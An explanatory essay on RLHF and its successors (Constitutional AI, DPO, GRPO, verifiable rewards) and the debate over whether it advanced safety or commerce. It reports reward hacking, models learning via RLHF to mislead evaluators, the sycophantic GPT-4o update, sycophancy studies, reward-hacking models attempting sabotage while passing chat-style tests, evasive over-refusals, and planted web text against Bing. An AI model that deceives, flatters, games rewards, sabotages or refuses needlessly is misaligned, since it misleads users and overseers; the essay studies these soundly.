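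Three other developers have explicitly said they used human judgements in RL. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a reward model trained on human preferences, which Alibaba used alongside automatic checks. The August 2025 model card for xAI's Grok 4 lists human feedback as one of several sources of reward. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had trained a GPT-4o update partly by rewarding answers that ChatGPT users had marked with a thumbs-up. It withdrew the update within days.

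Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, also from May 2025, mentions human feedback and AI feedback without explaining how Anthropic combined them. DeepSeek used reward models for R1, but trained the one for helpfulness on the judgements of another DeepSeek model instead of people's. Meta said it trained Llama 4 with RL and DPO, but did not say whether the RL used human judgements.

| What the developer has confirmed for 2025 or later | Developers |
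|---|---|
| RL with rewards from human judgements | Alibaba, OpenAI, xAI |
| Human preferences or feedback, with the connection to RL unstated | Anthropic, Google |
| A wider variant, such as DPO or AI feedback | DeepSeek, Meta |

All seven developers confirmed some form of preference-based training, but only three clearly confirmed RLHF in the strict sense. Google almost certainly uses it too, since it has reward models, human preferences and RL, and Anthropic probably does, which would make five of seven. Mistral used DPO in 2023, but that is too long ago to show what it does now. "Near-universal" is therefore a fair description of preference-based training among these developers, but an exaggeration for RLHF itself.

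Even these documents are becoming outdated, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists Gemini 4 Argon and several updates to the smaller models. A company that used human feedback in 2025 probably still uses some, but it could have cut the share of its training that depends on people without announcing it.

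## How competitors changed the method

Developers that had copied RLHF and university researchers soon began to replace parts of it. Anthropic used a model to do some of its human raters' work. A group at Stanford University found a way to train on comparisons without a reward model or RL. DeepSeek replaced PPO with an algorithm that needed less computation and then, for questions with checkable answers, stopped using preferences. These changes made training cheaper or simpler. It is harder to show that people prefer the resulting models to those trained with well-run RLHF.

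### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's change began with a fault in its assistant. In the data behind the company's April 2022 paper, crowdworkers had favoured evasive answers to sensitive questions. The assistant therefore often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that", and could keep doing so for the rest of a conversation. Fixing this with human feedback would have required collecting new labels under new instructions.

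*Constitutional AI* (December 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced the harmlessness labels with a short list of principles in plain English. The researchers called the list a constitution because they believed that anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose principles for it, even if they keep them hidden. They also point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarise what a model learns from them.

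Training begins with a supervised stage:

1. A model that Anthropic has trained with RLHF only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers instruct the same model to point out what is harmful in its answer. It writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
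3. They instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea.
4. They repeat the criticism and rewriting, four rounds in all, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

Anthropic had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had written the rest. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a new answer worked almost as well.

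In the RL stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. Another model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives them as options in a multiple-choice question that includes a principle, such as to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If this model gives option A a probability of 70 percent, the label for that pair is 0.7. The loss from the 2017 paper works with these graded labels as well as with 1 or 0. Anthropic found that they gave much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1.

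The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI judgements about harmlessness and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, so a model supplied more than half of the comparisons. Anthropic then trained the policy against the reward model.

To compare the result with RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two models replied at each turn and the worker picked the better reply. The workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. They judged the constitutional models, which were trained with AI feedback, significantly more harmless than models trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness, and they almost never evaded a question.

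But the test gave the new method an advantage. Anthropic told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, but it had given no such instruction when it collected the human harmlessness labels used to train the RLHF model. The workers were therefore judging that model by a standard it hadn't been trained to meet. The two models also had different starting points, because only the constitutional one had been through the supervised stage. A fairer test would have used human labels collected under the new instructions. The result doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do, but it does support Anthropic's practical argument that rewriting a principle is much quicker than relabelling a dataset.

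AI feedback didn't eliminate reward hacking either, because the policy was still trained against a learned reward model. Models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases to their answers. For example, when a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model answered no, explained why, and then assured the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were.

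### Direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and four colleagues at Stanford asked whether RLHF needed a separate reward model or RL at all. They considered RLHF complex and often unstable, since it involves training several models and having one of them write new answers throughout the RL stage.

Their derivation starts from the formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had given in 2019. With the normalizing term written out, it is

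$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To calculate it, one would have to score every answer the model could possibly write to the prompt, which is hopeless. But the formula can also run backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

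The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for both and disappears in the subtraction. If people preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, the loss for that comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

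The loss depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to the two answers, which are easy to compute. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to minimize the loss, just as it would have adjusted a reward model.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting model writes A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. People's choices fit a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal policy multiplies A's 0.2 by $e^2$ and leaves B's 0.8 unchanged, which gives 1.48 and 0.8. Their sum, 2.28, is $Z$, and dividing by it gives A a probability of 65 percent and B 35 percent.

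The gap between the two rewards can be recovered from the probabilities alone. A's probability has risen from 20 to 65 percent, and half the natural logarithm of 65/20 is 0.59. B's has fallen from 80 to 35 percent, which gives −0.41. Both numbers are 0.41 below the true rewards, so the gap between them is still exactly 1. A policy that has learned the right probabilities therefore contains the reward, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

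DPO training also gives more weight to comparisons that the policy currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments on controlling sentiment, summarising posts and replying to single messages, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. However, their largest model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest InstructGPT.

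The two methods have the same ideal result but can produce different ones in practice. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, usually written by the starting model, and generates no new ones during training. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that collecting all the comparisons at the start could produce strange behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, reports a related experiment in which a small model learned to imitate correct solutions. Solutions from the starting model worked as well at first as solutions from the model as it improved, but later in training the improving model's solutions worked much better. A developer that uses DPO can get some of this benefit by collecting new comparisons between rounds of training, as Meta did every week for Llama 2.

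DPO was attractive to new companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek because it removed the hardest engineering.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek also found a way to run the RL stage with fewer computing resources. PPO rewards a model for scoring higher than expected. The expected score comes from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model has to predict the final score from a half-written answer, which is difficult for any text and harder for long chains of reasoning, where the model being trained may later reverse its conclusion.

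Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in February 2024, drops the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and their average score serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their scores. The algorithm then uses this advantage in PPO's clipped formula.

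Take four answers to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

A correct answer counts three times as much when the model usually fails as when it usually succeeds. If all four answers are correct, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong.

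DeepSeek tested GRPO on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 64 answers per question and a trained reward model. The model's score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the harder MATH set. When the researchers let the model attempt each problem many times, its most common answer was right more often after RL, but the model was no more likely to find the right answer at least once. They concluded that RL seemed to bring out answers the model could already give. The 2019 formula for the ideal policy predicts this, because it only changes how likely each answer is.

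GRPO's advantage over PPO appears to be mostly that it needs less tuning, memory and computing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the two on the MATH benchmark, and PPO did much worse with a setting that most open-source versions use by default. After DeepSeek tuned that setting, PPO nearly matched GRPO. But tuning takes extra runs, and PPO still needed memory and computing for its value model.

### Rewards from automatic checks

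GRPO works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* still used a reward model, but for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, the company used a program to score answers to most reasoning questions. The program compared final maths answers with known solutions or ran code against tests. R1-Zero, R1's predecessor in the same paper, trained only on these scores and a small set of formatting rules, without supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on problems from the AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

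DeepSeek chose these verifiable rewards because it had found that policies exploit learned reward models during long training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each question. In a way, DeepSeek had returned to the kind of RL that preceded the 2017 paper, in which a few lines of code could determine the winner of a game. Its method was limited in the same way, because some tasks are hard to score automatically. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically, and it named writing as another task that is hard to build a reliable reward for.

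The KL penalty also matters less with such rewards, because a program that compares two numbers is as reliable for unusual answers as for ordinary ones. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's weight at 0.001, down from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the starting model in the formula with the current one every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to read, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To turn it into a product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

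1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A model produced thousands more examples in the same style, people checked them, and DeepSeek used them for supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model trained with RL on checkable questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. DeepSeek had this model write many answers, selected good ones, and fine-tuned on them along with material on other subjects.
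4. A second RL stage of 1,700 steps covered checkable questions and, in the last 400 steps, general requests that a reward model scored.

DeepSeek used preferences only in those last 400 steps, and took them from its earlier model V3 rather than from people. V3 compared pairs of answers to provide training data for the helpfulness reward model. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the winners were about as long as the losers overall. This dealt with the bias towards long answers that OpenAI had run into in 2020 and again with ChatGPT. A separate reward model for safety learned from answers individually marked safe or unsafe.

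DeepSeek stopped after a few hundred steps of this because more could lead to reward hacking, the problem that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in 2020. Even so, the last stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how much users would like an answer, from 62.1 to 87.6, and on ArenaHard, a similar test, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME accuracy barely moved. However, ArenaHard uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, and DeepSeek had given V3 the same style of judging instructions, so the gain may partly reflect what language models rate highly in an answer.

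### Did competition improve it?

| Change | Who introduced it | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff | Human labels for harmlessness |
| DPO, May 2023 | Stanford University | The reward model and RL |
| GRPO, February 2024 | DeepSeek, a newcomer | PPO's value model |
| Verifiable rewards in R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek | The reward model, for checkable questions |

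Competition was at most one of several causes of these changes. Two of the three originators, DeepSeek and Anthropic, compete with OpenAI. DeepSeek had an obvious commercial reason to save computing, and Anthropic had one to stop its assistant from dodging questions. But Anthropic also wanted to find ways to supervise systems that might outperform people, a problem that had interested Christiano since before there was a market for such assistants. The change that did most to make preference-based training easy for small companies came from Stanford, which had no chatbot to sell.

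All three groups published their methods in enough detail for others to use. Anthropic put its principles and prompts online, and DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. Each group also relied on earlier publications. The Stanford derivation begins with OpenAI's 2019 formula, and GRPO modifies PPO. The published record leaves out what developers kept private, so it probably makes the process look more open than it was.

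All of the changes made the method cheaper, but the evidence that they produced better answers is weaker. DPO matched RLHF on small models, GRPO narrowly beat a well-tuned PPO, and Anthropic's comparison used a standard that its RLHF model had not been trained on. Verifiable rewards produced a large and clear gain, but in maths and code, where answers could be checked without human preferences.

### How much still rests on human comparisons

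No reliable figure exists for the share of later training that depends on people's comparisons, and most developers' documents from 2025 are too vague to support an estimate. Even for R1, which DeepSeek described in detail, the share depends on what one counts. About 45 percent of its RL questions were general requests (66,000, against 80,000 with checkable answers), but these appeared in less than a quarter of the steps in the second RL stage and were not used in the first stage. The helpfulness reward was based on preferences from DeepSeek's V3 model rather than from people.

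Some human preferences may have reached R1 indirectly. DeepSeek noticed that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had trained some of those models on people's choices, so V3 may have learned the labelers' preferences, including their preference for long answers, before DeepSeek used it to judge pairs of answers.

At least one open recipe still has a separate preference stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, places preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and RL. *WildTrace* (2026) trains Olmo 3 models in that order, with DPO for the preference stage and GRPO for the RL. The order resembles OpenAI's from 2022, but DPO, a university's method, replaces the reward model, and GRPO, a newcomer's algorithm, replaces PPO. Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF* says that some details will change but "the core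 practices are stable". That is fair for the general idea of turning preferences into training, but less true of the components, since each of them, including the human rater, now has a published substitute.

Researchers are also trying to replace trained reward models with written criteria, an approach similar to Anthropic's use of principles. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a general-purpose model that judges answers against a rubric averaged 89.4 across tests of reward models, compared with 84.3 for the strongest conventional open reward model. The researchers refined only the text that guides the judge and did not train the judge itself. The tests measure how well a judge picks the better answer, so they don't establish that training with it would produce a better chatbot.

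People's choices are still useful for deciding the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each research question, and rewards it when the rubric gives a higher score to the report that people preferred. These rubrics did better than general ones written by people. Adding a model's rating of the rubric's quality to the reward helped slightly, but most of the improvement came from human preferences. With the preference reward alone, the preferred report scored higher about 65 percent of the time. Either the rubrics missed much of what people cared about, or people disagreed with one another, as OpenAI's labelers and researchers had over summaries in 2020.

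## Whether it was a safety advance or a commercial one

RLHF helped companies sell chatbots, so its spread is weak evidence of how they treat safety measures that only cost them money. Its commercial value doesn't show whether it made AI safer, because a method can both reduce risk and earn money.

### Christiano's case for the research

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that it is hard to work on the difficult problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) before someone has built the basic solution. He expected that people would find more capable systems hard to judge, and worried that one might behave well until it had a chance to cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. RLHF couldn't fix these problems, but they were speculative, and he thought few people would care about that limitation while nobody had built RLHF and AI systems still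 had plenty of ordinary faults it could fix.

A working system also lets researchers test their predictions. Christiano thought safety researchers were putting too much trust in weak arguments about how RLHF would eventually fail. With RLHF, they could train a model to overpower or mislead its evaluators in a controlled setting and study what happened.

His third reason is that more ambitious proposals need the same parts. In debate, for example, the human judge's time is expensive, so the AI systems have to learn from few verdicts, the problem a reward model addresses. Recursive reward modeling also builds on RLHF. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often dismisses such plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants, and that engineers can build complex things in small steps.

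The case for Christiano's work is weakest on what the early start achieved. He concedes that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from debate and similar methods with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong about the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and worked on approaches that suited small models, which he calls the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

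Anthropic's Constitutional AI is some evidence for his view. It replaced people's judgements of harmlessness with a model's but kept the reward model and the RL. Anthropic could try this within months of its first RLHF paper because it already had a working system.

Christiano does not count all progress on RLHF as progress on safety. He would exclude, for example, a project that only makes a chatbot more pleasant. He wants research on tasks that people can't easily judge, failures too rare to appear in the training data, and cases where a model seems to have information that is missing from its answers to users.

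### The charge that it sped up AI

The main objection is that useful AI attracts investment, and investment brings dangerous AI closer before anyone knows how to control it. Habryka supported this objection by estimating that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to spending on AI. He guessed that total spending in 2023 was $200–500 billion and assumed that about half of this could vary from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to how well AI products were doing. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of this amount, which he thought was about right for the most successful AI product of recent years.

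Christiano objected that if people estimated the effects of OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and every other cause in this way, the total would be far more than the variation they were trying to explain. He later pointed out a consideration in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. If spending typically varies by $100 billion, it takes a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each to produce that variation, not ten:

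$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

An effect of $10 billion would then explain only 1 percent of the variance, so it is a less extravagant claim than it sounds.

The two men also estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building AGI, where he thought each dollar would have three to five times the usual effect. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He was more worried about the number of companies joining in, and considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the laboratories already working on AGI. Another commenter replied that large companies might support regulation, since they can afford its costs more easily than smaller competitors.

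These figures are for ChatGPT, not for RLHF. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, which would come to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would give it much less. He made a separate "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days closer. Nobody can check these guesses, but even Habryka's amount to only months.

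Whether a few weeks matter depends on what people would have done with them. Christiano argues that little work to reduce AI risk was happening in any given week of 2018, so losing a week did little harm. He also thinks that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate language models for longer and then suddenly spend more once they noticed. One commenter replied that it would be even better if people noticed and then decided not to rush.

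In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another critic argues that if other people would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replies that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if it would have happened anyway. This is a reasonable answer, but it applies to the costs as well. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year or two, it brought forward both the safety research that depends on RLHF and the products.

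### What reinforcement learning added

Much of this dispute depends on how much RLHF improved OpenAI's models. The best public test compares text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, with text-davinci-002, which learned only by imitation. Both started from GPT-3.5. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the 002 model imitated answers written by people and model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Since both models learned from human judgements, the comparison shows what the reward model and RL added to a simpler use of people's ratings, not the value of human feedback as a whole.

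*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, such as finding the names in a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 003 model did about as well as 002 on most of them, but worse overall at classifying a text's sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ye, Chen and colleagues concluded that RLHF made answers more like a person's without directly improving performance.

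In *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale AI reported a test with more favourable results. The table shows some results from both comparisons.

| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about features of laptops, no examples (Ye and colleagues) | 86.4% correct | 83.8% correct |
| The same, with three examples (Ye and colleagues) | 85.4% correct | 85.9% correct |
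| Sentiment of 250 Yelp reviews, with four examples (Scale) | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| Average length of a one-sentence summary (Scale) | 23 words | 42 words |

The gap on the Yelp reviews is only 11 reviews and could be due to chance. Without examples, 003 was over 30 percent more accurate than 002 and matched 002's performance with examples. It also wrote rhyming poems, which 002 mostly failed to do. Scale's workers preferred 003's explanations of its answers about 75 percent of the time, even though 002 had seen an example of an explanation and 003 had not. Scale had supplied the human feedback for 003, so it had an interest in a good result, but it published the tests in which 003 did worse.

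The results suggest that RLHF made the model easier to instruct but not more knowledgeable. This would help developers who put examples in every prompt less than people who just type a question, which is how most people use a chatbot. The method could therefore be commercially valuable even though it barely changed scores on standard tests. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data, so RL may not be the only cause of these results.

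The comparison also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Christiano thought mattered more. One commenter likewise attributed most of the excitement to a free, convenient chat interface. Another disagreed because he had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Developers got 003 only two days before ChatGPT's release, too little time to see how much attention the model would have attracted by itself.

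Average scores on ordinary tasks are also weak evidence of how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a large company. Habryka therefore thought Microsoft's hostile Bing chatbot was such strong evidence, although he was guessing how it had been trained. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. But the chatbot also searched the web, and users were planting text online for it to find, a kind of attack that the tests of 002 and 003 did not cover.

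### What the method does not fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. Developers could reasonably solve the tractable problems by doing RLHF better, such as by choosing more representative or less rushed raters. The fundamental problems would need a different method, or other safety measures to compensate for them. Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction is not sharp.

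One fundamental problem is that people can't reliably judge difficult work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked a model's summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, people overlooked security flaws that an AI assistant had introduced into their code. A reward model that learns from such judgements will reward answers with errors that people don't notice.

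Comparisons also leave out how much better one option is. Suppose people always recognise answer A as worth 1. Answer B is worth 10 when they see its merits, which happens 40 percent of the time, but they otherwise think it is worth 0. On average they value B at 4, yet they choose A 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these choices into a difference in scores of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

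Training therefore favours A, although B is worth four times as much on average.

A similar problem arises when people want different things. In the papers by OpenAI and Anthropic that Casper and colleagues cite, agreement among labelers, or between labelers and researchers, ranged from 63 to 77 percent. Standard RLHF treats the disagreement as noise and fits one reward function for everyone, so the majority's preference prevails. Collecting more data would make the estimate of that preference more precise, but wouldn't help the minority.

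Even with a perfect reward, a policy can learn to pursue something that only correlated with the reward in training, and then behave badly when the correlation no longer holds. Users can also find prompts that get around a model's training, as they did with many chatbots in 2023. Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of safety measures that fail in different ways, though they warn that such measures are hard to find because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general.

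The most worrying problem for safety is that RLHF rewards what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. The robot gripper in 2017, for example, learned to appear to grasp its object without doing so. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found the same problem in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). When people had three to ten minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming tasks, RLHF made the models better at convincing them that an answer was right, but no better at getting it right. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming tasks. The researchers had not set out to train deceptive models. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators, but the results support Christiano's view that ordinary RLHF needs something added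 to it as tasks get harder.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, the difference between what users approve of and what benefits them caused a problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw the problem by 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

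In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing "too much on short-term feedback". In a later, more specific account, it said the update had combined several changes that each looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

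OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that if a developer uses human approval both to train a model and to test it, the test is likely to miss the same faults as the training.

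The incident does not show that learning from human judgements always produces flattery. OpenAI's main reward had restrained flattery, although the company did not explain how much of that reward came from people. Labelers who follow written instructions can mark down a flattering answer that the user would have enjoyed. A reward that came directly from customers would be harder to correct because it would measure their enjoyment.

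Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found evidence that this is a general problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its models on those ratings would have a more popular product that gave worse advice.

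Other research from 2025 concerns a complaint that critics had made to Christiano, that RLHF hides problems without solving them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage in other situations. After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. RLHF had therefore hidden the problem from the most obvious tests, but RLHF on a wider range of situations was one of the remedies that worked.

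### Whether a method can be both

Safety and commercial value largely coincide in everyday use. InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3, so it was less likely to mislead people and more useful to OpenAI's customers. Christiano thought it unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it better at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones.

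RLHF was both a safety advance and a commercial one. The harm it prevents counts as a safety benefit whatever its developers' motives and however much they profit. The safety advance was real but limited, because RLHF reduced faults that people could recognise. Christiano worried most about systems whose work people can't judge. For that problem, RLHF was a starting point, and its value depends on whether the methods built on it succeed.

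Safety and profit conflict when customers like something that is bad for them, as they did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat faults such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when its tests with users look good, which may mean holding back a model that customers prefer.
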